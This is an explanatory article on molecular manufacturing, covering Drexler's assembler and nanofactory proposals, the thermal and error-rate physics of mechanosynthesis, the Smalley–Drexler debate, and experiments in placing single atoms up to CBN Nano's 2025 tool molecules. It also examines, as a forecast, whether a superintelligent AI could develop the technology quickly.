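# Molecular manufacturing, cheap matter, and whether superintelligent AI could take it beyond human understanding

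## What molecular manufacturing means and what is claimed for it

Molecular manufacturing, often called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making things in which very small machines press reactive molecules onto chosen sites on a growing object, so that each chemical bond forms where the design calls for it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out most of the proposal in two books, published in 1986 and 1992. He argued that factories of this kind could turn simple chemicals into large, nearly flawless products within hours, for roughly what basic chemicals cost today. Nobody has built such a factory. The idea has lately mattered most to people who forecast the effects of advanced AI, because some of them expect an AI far more capable than any human scientist to develop it quickly, perhaps in forms that people could not understand.

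### The scale of atoms and the energies that hold them

A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre. An atom in an ordinary metal is about a quarter of a nanometre across, and the centres of two bonded carbon atoms are about 0.15 nm apart. If an atom were the size of a small marble, Drexler writes in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a fairly complex molecule would be the size of a fist. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms.

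Breaking a typical bond between two carbon atoms takes between three and four electronvolts (eV), one electronvolt being the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The random thermal motion of atoms at room temperature has a characteristic energy, usually written kT, of about 0.026 eV. The bond energy is about 140 times larger. The chance that heat alone gathers the energy E needed to break the bond in one place falls off as e^(−E/kT), which here is about 10⁻⁶⁰, so a well-bonded solid keeps its structure at room temperature more or less for ever.

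Placing an atom is still difficult because heat shakes the tool. A floppy arm a few nanometres long would move by more than the width of an atom. According to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, the solution is an extremely stiff arm, which makes diamond the natural choice because it is the stiffest material available. This is why carbon comes up so often in the literature on molecular manufacturing, as do "diamondoid" materials, which are stiff, densely bonded solids similar to diamond.

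### From Feynman's lecture to *Nanosystems*

On 29 December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman gave an informal talk, full of jokes and rough calculations, to the American Physical Society at the California Institute of Technology. In the published version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) calculated that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin if shrunk 25,000 times, with each printed dot still 32 metal atoms across. He also proposed a way to build tiny machines. An operator would use remote-controlled hands at one-quarter scale to make ten sets of hands a quarter of that size, then repeat the process at smaller scales, improving the precision of the tools at every stage. He imagined eventually making a billion lathes, each 1/4,000 of normal size. Since 4,000 cubed is 64 billion, all of them together would use less than 2 percent of the material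 in one ordinary lathe, and Feynman concluded that the materials would cost nothing.

Feynman asked only near the end of the lecture what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one, "within reason", by which he excluded chemically unstable arrangements. He saw nothing in the principles of physics against it. He also guessed that by the time physicists could make molecules this way, chemists would have learned to synthesise anything they liked, so the method would be useless. He described no way to hold an atom or make it bond in the right place, so the lecture supports only the fairly modest claim that no known physical law forbids building things this way. Scientists seldom cited the lecture in the next twenty years.

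Drexler's *Engines of Creation* took its mechanism for molecular manufacturing from biology. Older technology, from chipped flint to silicon chips, handles atoms in bulk, but the ribosome, a molecular machine found in every cell, reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order it specifies. Drexler proposed that engineers would first design new protein machines, then use them to build machines from tougher materials, and that some of these second-generation machines would be *assemblers*.

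Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, defines an assembler as a device, similar to an industrial robot, that holds and positions reactive groups of atoms to control exactly where a reaction takes place. It would perform *mechanosynthesis*, which is chemical synthesis in which mechanical positioning determines where a bond forms or breaks. If a reaction would not occur by itself, the assembler's arm could supply the missing energy by pushing. In a popular account from 1991, reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), Drexler compared each molecular tool to a single-shot stapler. The tool has a handle for the arm to grip and carries a few atoms, which it attaches to the workpiece by a chemical reaction, leaving the tool empty. Freitas estimated that the smallest assembler with two arms and its own computer would contain about 86 million atoms in a cube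 88 nm on a side. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, which is the basis for claims of explosive growth in output.

Molecular machines already perform a range of basic functions in cells, and engineers can combine parts that perform such functions into complex machines. From these two facts, Drexler concluded that assemblers "definitely are feasible" and that these developments would spread worldwide within ten to fifty years, so by 2036 at the latest. Both facts are well established, but they don't seem sufficient to support his conclusion. The ribosome makes one kind of bond, in water, and its product is a soft chain that then folds up. Drexler himself notes that no cell makes diamond fibre. He argues that evolution had no easy way to abandon protein once life depended on it, which reasonably explains why cells lack such machines but doesn't establish that the machines would work.

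*Nanosystems* (1992) is a technical treatise that grew out of a course Drexler taught at Stanford and his doctoral thesis at MIT. Its first part covers the physics: how far heat displaces a tool, how often a placement goes wrong, how radiation damages small machines, and how much energy moving parts waste. The second part covers designs for bearings, gears, motors, mechanical computers and a complete manufacturing system, and the third covers possible routes to them from chemistry and protein engineering. In an appendix, Drexler defends the method of using known physics to show what future machines could do before anyone can build them, which he also calls exploratory engineering.

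The proposed machinery also changed. The assembler in *Engines of Creation* is a box with a stubby arm, reading a tape. By 1992 the design centred on a factory, which later writers call a *nanofactory*, an enclosed system in which many fixed molecular machines together make large products. *Looking Forward*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, compares it to an automated plant with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, but a million times smaller and working a million times faster. The change matters for self-copying. Freitas distinguishes a "unit" model, in which each device copies itself, from a "factory" model, in which no single device can copy itself but the whole collection can make every part of a second collection. He cites a colleague's comparison of the factory model to an ant colony, in which the workers never reproduce.

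Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field as a possible source of catastrophic risk, lists the headline capabilities Drexler calculated in *Nanosystems*. The main ones are below, with some everyday or biological comparisons.

| Quantity | Figure in *Nanosystems* | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in positioning a reactive molecule | about 0.1 nm | a carbon–carbon bond is about 0.15 nm long |
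| Operations per device | over 10⁶ per second | a fast enzyme processes almost 10⁶ molecules per second |
| Time to assemble a 1 kg object | under 10⁴ seconds | 10⁴ seconds is 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Time for a production system to double its capital stock | under 10⁴ seconds | fast-growing bacteria double in about 20 minutes |
| Tensile strength of large components | over 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | strong steel wire reaches 2 to 3 × 10⁹ pascals |

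Drexler himself made the enzyme comparison in the 1986 description of the assembler that Freitas and Merkle quote, and it makes the second row seem less outlandish. The third row is more ambitious. If each operation adds one atom, assembling a kilogram of carbon in 10⁴ seconds takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once.

All of the *Nanosystems* figures come from calculation, and no experiment has come close to achieving them all together. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the question for Congress in 2006. By Open Philanthropy's account, the committee found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to treat them as a reliable forecast, because it held that nobody could yet predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems would eventually reach. A 2004 report from Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, though it gave the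 subject only a couple of pages and mostly addressed the free-standing assemblers of 1986. Open Philanthropy interviewed five people in 2014 and 2015, including Drexler, and knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. It acknowledges that its write-up, which a former colleague of Drexler's prepared, relies on his perspective.

### What people now sell as nanotechnology

Drexler used "nanotechnology" for this programme in 1986, but the word has since taken on a much broader meaning. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines it broadly enough to include carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold themselves into designed shapes) and the microscopes that image single atoms. Open Philanthropy counts none of these as atomically precise manufacturing, because none of them allows programmable manufacture of large structures. Manufacturers of carbon nanotubes,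 for instance, typically grow them in bulk in a hot reactor, without choosing where each atom goes, and get a mixture of lengths and diameters.

The commercial success of nanomaterials is poor evidence that molecular manufacturing is coming. The 2015 US budget gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative more than $1.5 billion, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards atomically precise manufacturing in it. Some of the same research may still be useful, since DNA origami and microscopes that move atoms are two of the candidate starting points for molecular manufacturing.

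### The "universal assembler"

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that assemblers would place atoms in "almost any reasonable arrangement", and a note at the back adds that they will not be able to build everything that could exist. Many people mistakenly believe he claimed that an assembler could build anything at all. Rudy Baum, introducing a debate in *Chemical & Engineering News* between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley over whether assemblers are physically possible, wrote that the assemblers in the book could "build anything with absolute precision". Freitas found the phrase "universal assembler" only in a section heading of *Engines of Creation*, and nowhere in *Nanosystems*.

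Drexler is partly to blame. He wrote the heading, and in the passage beneath it he promises "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", which most readers will not take as a restriction. He has since narrowed the claim. He told Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing does not include a device that can make any possible object. He has also called "atom by atom" construction a technically inaccurate popularization, since the machines would mostly handle small reactive molecules.

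The narrower version is also easier to defend. Some arrangements of atoms would fall apart or rearrange. Others may be stable once finished but have no sequence of stable intermediate steps leading to them, or no tool that can reach the site where the next piece has to go. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told Open Philanthropy that the approach would be feasible only with a limited range of materials. Drexler might not disagree, since *Nanosystems* deals mainly with stiff carbon-rich solids. Showing that an assembler could not make these solids would therefore badly damage the proposal, while showing that it could not make some other particular substance would do little harm.

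### The argument in seven steps

The full argument, from chemistry to an AI that leaves people behind, runs as follows.

1. **Machines can place atoms.** A molecular tool can bring a reactive group to a chosen site, precisely and reliably enough to build a designed structure.
2. **Placement scales up.** Enormous numbers of such machines can work together and turn out objects that weigh kilograms.
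3. **The products would be cheap.** If a factory can make another factory, the price of its products falls towards the price of feedstock (the simple molecules that go in) and energy.
4. **A route exists from present tools.** Today's proteins, DNA structures or microscopes can build something that builds something better, and so on up to the first nanofactory.
5. **AI could find that route largely by calculation.** A superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work, could design the machines and the steps towards them with few experiments.
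6. **It could do so fast**, in much less time than human laboratories would need.
7. **People could not keep up.** Either the technology would arrive before institutions could plan for it, or it would take forms that no human could understand.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about physics and chemistry, and step 3 is a claim about economics. Step 4 is mostly about laboratory engineering. It can fail even if steps 1 and 2 are true, because a machine may be physically possible without any buildable series of cruder machines leading to it. Steps 5 and 6 are claims about AI, though step 5 also depends on how accurately anyone can compute a chemical reaction before trying it. Step 7 is equally about AI and people.

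Drexler's two books contain steps 1 to 4. Steps 5 to 7 belong mainly to later writing on advanced AI, although *Engines of Creation* anticipated automated engineering design. A person can accept the first four steps and reject the rest, or believe a superintelligence would be an excellent engineer but doubt that diamond-like machinery works. Cheapness and incomprehensibility are also independent, since an expensive factory could make devices that nobody understands and a cheap one could make ordinary chairs.

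## How atoms could be placed by mechanical control

The first of the seven steps, placing atoms by machine, depends on one operation that a factory would repeat an enormous number of times. Much like a stapler, a tool bonds a few atoms to a chosen site and withdraws without them. Heat can spoil the tool's aim as it approaches and the chemistry as it withdraws, and much of the argument over molecular manufacturing concerns one of these two problems.

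### One placement from start to finish

The tool that theorists have studied most carries a carbon dimer, which is two carbon atoms bonded to each other. Freitas and Ralph Merkle first described it in 2002. The tool's body is a small cage of carbon atoms that fits on the end of a positioning arm. Two germanium atoms set into the cage hold the dimer at the tip.

The target is a diamond surface, which normally reacts with very little because hydrogen atoms cap its outermost carbons. A second tool therefore has to pull the hydrogen off the chosen site. This leaves dangling bonds, unpaired electrons that will bond with almost anything. The work needs an extremely good vacuum because a stray molecule of water or oxygen could bond to the site before the dimer does.

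The arm now lowers the dimer onto the bare site. Many reactions have an energy barrier that the atoms must cross before a new bond forms. In a flask, they cross it when random thermal motion happens to give them enough energy, but an arm can help by pushing. A force of one nanonewton acting over a tenth of a nanometre does about 0.6 eV of work, and at room temperature each 0.06 eV taken off a barrier makes a reaction ten times faster. The push could therefore make a slow reaction up to ten billion times faster.

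The contact also has to last long enough for the atoms to react. Atoms vibrate about 10¹³ times a second, so a tool held at the site for a tenth of a microsecond gives them about a million chances to react. For the reaction to fail less than once in 10¹⁵ placements, the remaining energy barrier can be no higher than about 0.27 eV.

Pulling the tool away is harder. The dimer is now bonded to the germanium behind it and the diamond in front of it, and the retreating arm stretches both sets of bonds. If the germanium bonds break, the dimer stays on the diamond, as intended, but if the diamond bonds break, it leaves with the tool. The tool could also tear an atom out of the surface or leave a piece of itself behind.

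Germanium helps because it binds carbon fairly weakly. A typical germanium–carbon bond takes about 2.5 eV to break, compared with about 3.6 eV for a carbon–carbon bond. In 2006, Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators published simulations that used more than 100,000 hours of processor time. The germanium tool in the simulations placed its dimer correctly on one face of diamond both at room temperature and at 80 K (about −193 °C). A version with silicon, which binds carbon more tightly, worked only at 80 K.

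The original proposal included no sensor to detect whether or where the dimer had landed. The arm would work by dead reckoning, so reliable placement has to come from the arm's stiffness and the choice of bonds.

### How far heat moves the tool

An arm that resists displacement behaves like a spring. If its stiffness is kₛ, moving the tip a distance x off target takes an energy of ½kₛx². Heat supplies such energies at random, and the chance of finding the tip at x falls off as e^(−kₛx²/2kT). This is a bell curve centred on the target, with a standard deviation of

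σ = √(kT/kₛ)

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Scanning probe microscopes, which image and move single atoms with a very sharp tip, can already reach a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre (N/m). With these values, σ is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nm.

Neighbouring sites on a common face of diamond are about 0.25 nm apart. The tip would have to stray more than half that distance, about six standard deviations, to end up nearer to a neighbour than to its target. The chance of this is around 3 in 10 billion for any one neighbour. Small aiming errors don't add up from one layer to the next, because a bond pulls its atoms into their proper positions as it forms.

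The result depends heavily on the arm's shape. For a solid rod fixed at one end, stiffness grows with the fourth power of the thickness and falls with the cube of the length. A diamond rod 20 nm long and 2 nm thick has a stiffness of only 0.3 N/m, so its tip wanders by about 0.12 nm and would often end up nearer the wrong site. Doubling the thickness to 4 nm makes the rod sixteen times stiffer, and the tip then wanders by only 0.03 nm. A protein rod of that size would wander by about half a nanometre, because protein is several hundred times softer than diamond. This is why Drexler's arms are short and fat, and why the one in *Nanosystems* contains about four million atoms.

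*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the whole loop from the tool tip, back through the arm and its mounting, to the workpiece must be stiff, not just the arm. The parts of the loop act like springs joined end to end, so one soft joint can undo the benefit of a rigid arm.

Critics have found little wrong with this part of Drexler's case. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, worked through the early chapters of Drexler's *Nanosystems* while preparing to move atoms at Stanford. He objected to several of Drexler's approximations but accepted the mathematics of positional uncertainty. He also agreed that heat matters far more than quantum effects for parts larger than a nanometre at room temperature, though he thinks friction is the more serious worry.

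### How often the wrong bond forms or breaks

Good aim doesn't guarantee the right reaction. Suppose two outcomes compete, such as the dimer staying on the diamond or leaving with the tool, and the wrong one has to get over an energy barrier that is higher by ΔE. The wrong outcome then occurs, relative to the right one, in a proportion of roughly

e^(−ΔE/kT)

At room temperature, an energy margin of 0.5 eV gives an error rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one error in 250 million operations. Doubling the margin to 1 eV squares the error rate to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, or one error in about 60 million billion operations.

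According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler's minimal diamond-building assembler in *Nanosystems* could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations, and he anticipated one in 10¹⁵ for mature systems. In a popular account he gave one in a trillion. One error in 10⁸ makes sense for a device of about 20 million atoms. If each atom took one operation, copies would average 0.2 errors, and about four in five would be perfect. At one error in 10¹⁵, diamond would have one misplaced atom in every cube 18 micrometres on a side, or about 50 billion in a kilogram.

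By the formula, the lenient error rate needs a margin of just under 0.5 eV and the strict one about 0.9 eV. Both are plausible, since the germanium–carbon and carbon–carbon bonds differ by about 1.1 eV. But the margin varies with the kind of site. A growing part has edges, corners and half-finished rows, and if even a small share of its sites had a margin of only 0.3 eV, those sites would produce nearly all of the errors. Because the error rate depends exponentially on the margin, a simulation that overestimates a margin by 0.2 eV also underestimates the error rate by a factor of more than 2,000.

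Independent checks on these figures are hard to find. Rintamaki's review stops just before the chapters on placement errors and mechanosynthesis. He was wary of an earlier chapter's remark that mechanosynthesis is relatively insensitive to errors, and wanted experiments before anyone relied on it. The first carbon-placing experiments, in 2026, failed in 13 of 197 attempts at 4 K. That failure rate is millions of times higher than one in 10⁸, though early laboratory failures can have many causes besides heat.

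### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a hollow ball of sixty carbon atoms. He was enthusiastic about nanotechnology in its broader sense and credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the field. In the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, he argued that assemblers were impossible for two reasons.

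Smalley called the first the problem of fat fingers. In a chemical reaction, he wrote, the new bond depends on the positions of all the atoms nearby, perhaps five to fifteen of them. An assembler would need many manipulators at once to control each one. Because manipulators are themselves made of atoms, that many would not fit into a region about a nanometre across.

The second problem, known as "sticky fingers," was that the manipulator's atoms would bond to the atom they were carrying, so the machine would often be unable to release it in the right spot. Smalley considered both problems fundamental.

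Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and several co-authors replied later that year. They said that many reactions have only two reactants, so a surface can hold one and a single tool the other. The other atoms nearby need no fingers because their own bonds hold them in place. They conceded that stickiness would make some reactions fail as Smalley described, but denied that it would make all of them fail. They also cited the ribosome, which positions molecules and releases them without trouble. They argued that if the two problems were fundamental, they would stop biological machines as well as artificial ones.

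They also pointed out a factual error. Smalley had assumed that each assembler would make a billion placements a second, but *Nanosystems* proposes a million. They said diamond-like machines running at the higher speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds.

Drexler then wrote two open letters in 2003 complaining that Smalley had misrepresented him. He said nobody had proposed what he called "Smalley fingers", because they would solve no problem. Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* makes the same point in a calmer tone. It says that making small building blocks is chemistry, and that engineers should analyse it with known reactions from organic synthesis and surface science.

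In the last exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December, Smalley agreed that such fingers could not work and that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he asked where an assembler would get its enzymes and how it would repair them. He argued that enzymes work in water, so a machine relying on them could make only the sort of materials that living things make, which do not include silicon crystals or steel. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley added, chemists had been missing it for centuries.

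Drexler answered that his machines would use neither enzymes nor solvents. Controlling the position of the reactants prevents most side reactions, because molecules that never meet can't react. With well-chosen reactants, he claimed, such machines could do a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together along a few directions would usually give the wrong product, and that Drexler lived in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want".

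The two finger arguments don't prove that mechanical control of atoms is impossible. Smalley himself granted that ribosomes do positional chemistry, which is enough to refute the claim that no machine can. Whether an atom sticks to the tool depends on which bond is weaker, and that depends on the materials. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate, which seems right based on the arguments of 2001.

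Smalley's final position is harder to dismiss. He allowed that mechanical placement may work for some reactions, but predicted that there would be too few to build much. Drexler's 2003 reply relied on general theory and *Nanosystems*, and did not list the reactions. A proper answer would list them and calculate a margin for each. Freitas and Merkle attempted this in 2008 with a set of nine tools made of hydrogen, carbon and germanium. By their calculations, the tools could make and reload one another and build diamond, graphite and similar solids. Their work is a serious reply for hydrocarbons, but it is entirely theoretical and doesn't cover most of the materials Smalley named.

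### Jones on heat, stickiness and loose surfaces

Richard Jones, a British polymer physicist, argued in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) and on a blog of the same name that Drexler's machines use the methods of large-scale mechanical engineering at a scale where matter behaves differently. He did not claim that the machines break any law of physics. He argued that cells work so well because evolution found designs that exploit the conditions at that scale, whereas Drexler's designs have to overcome them.

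One of these conditions is thermal motion. Everything at this scale shakes constantly. Proteins use the shaking to fold and to find the molecules they bind to, but a rigid machine has to suppress it. The stiffness formula addresses this well for a single arm, but less completely for a long train of gears and bearings, each with its own play. Rintamaki says that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with the criticisms in Jones's book, which he lists as positional uncertainty, the feasibility of mechanosynthesis and error correction. He had not yet reviewed the chapters on the last two, so only his claim about positional uncertainty has much support.

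Surfaces are also very sticky at this scale. Even with no chemical bonds between them, two flat diamond faces 0.3 nm apart attract each other with an energy of roughly half an electronvolt per square nanometre. For faces 10 nm square, that is about 50 eV, or some 2,000 times kT, so heat would never separate them. Drexler's designs mostly avoid the problem by having parts slide over one another at a fixed distance instead of separating. *Nanosystems* also has a section on adhesive interfaces, which use the attraction to hold parts together.

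Rintamaki is most critical of how Drexler treats friction between sliding parts. Drexler's simplest model of two sliding surfaces leaves out how they deform each other, which Rintamaki calls incorrect, and later research found more kinds of friction than the book accounts for. Experiments have also shown that some atomically smooth surfaces slide with almost no friction, so the size of the correction is uncertain. Rintamaki expects the extra friction to hurt Drexler's mechanical computers most and to have relatively little effect on building solid structures. If so, friction threatens a nanofactory's speed and efficiency more than its ability to place atoms.

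Jones's point about unstable surfaces matters for placement because a tool could reach a surface whose atoms are not where the design put them. An atom at the surface of a crystal has fewer neighbours than one inside, and it may shift to pair up its spare bonds. Jones pointed to calculations in which the outer layers of very small diamond particles rearranged into curved shells resembling graphite.

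The usual proposal for keeping surface atoms in place is to cap every site with hydrogen except the one in use. In simulations, capped diamond particles, including some with awkward shapes, have been stable at room temperature. But the most important sites are the ones a tool has just uncovered, where the atoms must stay in place until the next piece arrives. The stability of finished particles doesn't show that they will, so a designer has to check every intermediate stage of every part.

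He also asked how a factory could take in feedstock without letting in stray molecules. *Nanosystems* proposes pumps and sorting devices that would pass only the right molecule. The factory would depend on these devices, which nobody has built either.

### A design that avoids letting go

Several of these objections apply only when the tool carries the piece it is placing. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, a talk for a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) proposed a machine that works in liquid and whose tool carries no building blocks. A catalyst on the end of a moving arm touches a chosen site on the workpiece and makes it reactive, and the arm moves away. Building blocks about a nanometre across, dissolved in the liquid, then drift in and bind at the prepared sites. The operator washes in a different block for the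 next round.

The sticky-finger problem does not arise here, because the tool never holds a block. The process also needs no vacuum, and there is no bare diamond to rearrange itself. Much less stiffness is needed, because the sites are about 1 nm apart instead of 0.25 nm. Drexler calculated that with a stiffness of 0.25 N/m, a fortieth of the figure used above, the neighbouring site is eight standard deviations away and the chance of straying that far is less than 10⁻¹⁴.

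That figure covers thermal displacement alone. For the chemistry, he suggested a more modest target of fewer than one failure in a million at the right site and fewer than one unwanted reaction in a million at a wrong one. The reaction must be fast enough at the right site that it almost never fails, and slow enough elsewhere that it almost never happens. This requires the catalyst to be about 10¹² times more concentrated at the right site than at the wrong one, a ratio that only the position of the arm can provide.

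This machine would be more feasible, but it could not make the diamond-like solids on which *Nanosystems* bases its strength and speed figures. It would join fairly soft blocks, such as engineered proteins, in a liquid. Drexler presented it as an early generation that would help build later machines that use smaller blocks and stiffer materials. The objections about release, vacuum and bare surfaces would apply again as those machines came closer to making diamond.

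Thermal displacement and competing reactions affect every version of mechanosynthesis, in liquid or in vacuum, because both follow from the statistics of heat. Designers can reduce them with greater stiffness, wider spacing, better reactions or lower temperatures, but can't eliminate them. Jones's worry about surfaces applies only to bare, densely bonded solids. A reader commenting on his blog post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* rightly points out that molecular manufacturing isn't limited to one material, though the boldest claims for it do depend on these solids.

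### The 2006 review

The US National Research Council committee that reviewed the question for Congress in 2006 declined, in *A Matter of Size*, to treat Drexler's figures as a forecast, because it distinguished between what one can calculate and what one can predict. It held that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies of such systems, the range of reactions they would eventually manage, how perfect and complex their products would be, or which lines of research would lead to machines that greatly outperform biological ones.

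The formulas above show why the distinction is reasonable. It is easy to calculate the error rate for a stiffness of 10 N/m and a margin of 1 eV, but the formula takes that margin as an input. Whether real tools will have it at every site they need to work on depends on the chemistry. The committee's doubt therefore gives no more support to Smalley's claim of impossibility than to Drexler's figures.

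It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theoretical models. Few did so in the years that followed. In 2003, a Japanese group had lifted single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back by purely mechanical means. Rintamaki describes the period after that work as "a bit of an experimental dark age".

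## What has been built atom by atom so far

Physicists had been moving single atoms for more than a decade before the 2003 silicon experiment. Most of this work uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a metal needle that ideally ends in a single atom. The operator lowers the needle to within about a nanometre of a surface and applies a small voltage. Electrons then cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling, and the current drops roughly tenfold for each 0.1 nm the gap widens. As the needle sweeps over the surface, a circuit moves it up and down to keep the current steady, and the record of its height gives a picture of the atoms.

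### From xenon to silicon

In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported that they had dragged 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface with such a needle to spell out the company's initials. Xenon reacts with almost nothing, and the atoms rested on the cold metal. The experiment showed that people could put atoms where they wanted them, but it involved no chemical bonds.

By the mid-1990s, experimenters were breaking bonds too. They covered a silicon surface with hydrogen and used electrons from the needle to knock off chosen atoms. Researchers still make experimental electronics this way, according to *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025). They have built transistors and quantum devices around single atoms by uncovering a tiny patch of silicon and letting in a gas whose molecules stick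 only there. But the molecules land at random angles, and the method has reached atomic precision with only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

In 2019, a team from IBM and the University of Oxford made a ring of 18 carbon atoms by using a microscope tip to strip unwanted groups off a larger molecule. The carbons were already joined in the larger molecule, and the ring lay flat. Structures of this kind generally spread out along the surface. To build upwards, an experimenter needs one reactant on the surface and the other on the tip, as in mechanosynthesis.

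A few groups did this with force alone, using an atomic force microscope, which senses the push and pull between tip and surface instead of a current. In the 2003 experiment, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues removed and replaced silicon atoms by pressing a tip gently into the surface. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped single atoms between tip and surface at room temperature, and used silicon atoms to write "Si" in a layer of tin. In 2017, Taleana Huff and colleagues at the University of Alberta pushed single hydrogen atoms from a tip onto dangling bonds on silicon.

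In all three experiments, the tool was whatever cluster of atoms was at the end of the tip. Experimenters often repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface, which leaves an arrangement of atoms that nobody chose. Freitas and Merkle's earlier design for a germanium tool, by contrast, specifies the position of every atom.

### The attempt on diamond

Freitas and Merkle had meanwhile started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to build their tools and, in the long term, a working factory that would make diamond-like products. Its timetable had four stages: demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, build complex structures under programmed control, run many tools in parallel, and assemble the factory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

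The collaboration produced about a dozen journal papers, apparently all theoretical. Some of the results were discouraging. In its first simulations of the germanium tool, in 2004, the tool left its two carbon atoms on the diamond in only one run out of five, and the silicon version never did. The larger 2006 study found that the germanium tool worked reliably. The calculations also showed that two tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool touching the side of another would tear off a hydrogen atom and become unusable.

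Only one experimental team joined, and its leader, Philip Moriarty, was a sceptic. He had argued in 2004 that even the simplest placement on diamond was close to impossible in practice. He asked, for example, how an operator would locate one tool with the other for the step that removes hydrogen. He had also lost count of his own experiments in which a molecule stuck permanently to the tip when he tried to push it across a surface, an example of Smalley's sticky-finger problem. Moriarty still thought the idea worth testing, and according to a press release from the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008), he won a five-year British government grant of £1.53 million to try it.

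Ten months of work on diamond produced a few blurry images and no placements. Silicon is easier to work with. Passing a current through the sample heats it to about 1,200 °C, and it cools with large flat terraces. If the tip loses its sharp end, the operator can push it into the silicon to pick up a new one. Diamond is much more difficult to prepare, and it is too hard to reshape a tip, so Moriarty's group had to move each damaged tip to a metal sample for repair and then back. Without a clear picture of the surface, the group could not have told whether a placement had worked.

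The group switched to silicon after about a year and had more success. It used a tip to mechanically flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth, but this added nothing to the surface. In January 2015, Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues applied for funding to build a three-dimensional nanoparticle one atom at a time, a goal that their proposal, *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, called exceptionally challenging. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

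A computational physicist who reviewed this record in 2023 called the diamond research "fairly dead", with hardly any papers after 2013, but defended it as honest science. The reviewer guessed that at the current pace a nanofactory would take at least another sixty years, if it ever came. Nobody has reported placing a carbon atom mechanically, so the verdict still holds for diamond. It was reasonable on the public evidence, but some of the research had continued inside a company.

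### CBN Nano Technologies

Damian Allis, a modeller, joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, according to his biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports, bought the firm in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies, based in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main experimental papers, and the Canadian government has paid for part of the work. A patent on the company's methods appeared in 2023, but its first scientific paper on the tools came only in August 2025.

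Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes molecules that could serve as tools. Each has a germanium atom at the centre and four short arms, each ending in iodine. Researchers deposited these molecules on a silicon surface, where three arms bind as legs and the fourth points away. Removing the iodine from the free arm exposes a carbon atom with two hydrogens, which is about the smallest useful piece of carbon a tool could carry.

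In December 2025, Barrera and colleagues described the instrument, which they call an inverted-mode microscope. Microscopes of this type normally use a sharp tip to examine a flat surface, but in this one the flat part moves. It is a silicon chip 3 mm square with a pyramid about 0.2 mm tall. Heating blunts the top of the pyramid into a clean terrace tens of nanometres across, where the building takes place. Below the terrace is a second piece of silicon with tall molecules scattered over it.

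When the chip sweeps across one of these molecules, the molecule acts as the needle, and the instrument records a picture of the chip. Another molecule, usually far enough away that the two pictures don't overlap, produces a second picture of the same terrace. An operator can therefore use one molecule to examine and change a site, then check the result with a fresh one. The usual uncertainty about the tip largely disappears because chemists make all the molecules to the same design. Some molecules land in the wrong position, but they give poor pictures or none, so the operator can avoid them.

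The company's main tool molecule is a small cage, similar to a fragment of diamond, with one germanium atom in it. Three flexible legs anchor the cage to the lower silicon. A pair of carbon atoms sits on top of the germanium, and an iodine atom caps the pair. The cap keeps the tool from reacting until the operator needs it. The molecules are too far apart to touch, so they don't fuse as the diamond tools did in the simulations.

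The first test was to take hydrogen off the chip. The operator removed the iodine cap, lined the bare carbon up with a hydrogen atom on the chip, set the voltage to zero and brought the two together. Barrera and colleagues calculated that the hydrogen has to cross a barrier of about 1.2 eV when the gap is wide. As the gap closes, the barrier shrinks and eventually vanishes, so the hydrogen moves across even at 4.4 K (about −269 °C), where heat barely helps. Drexler's proposal relies on this effect of pushing atoms together.

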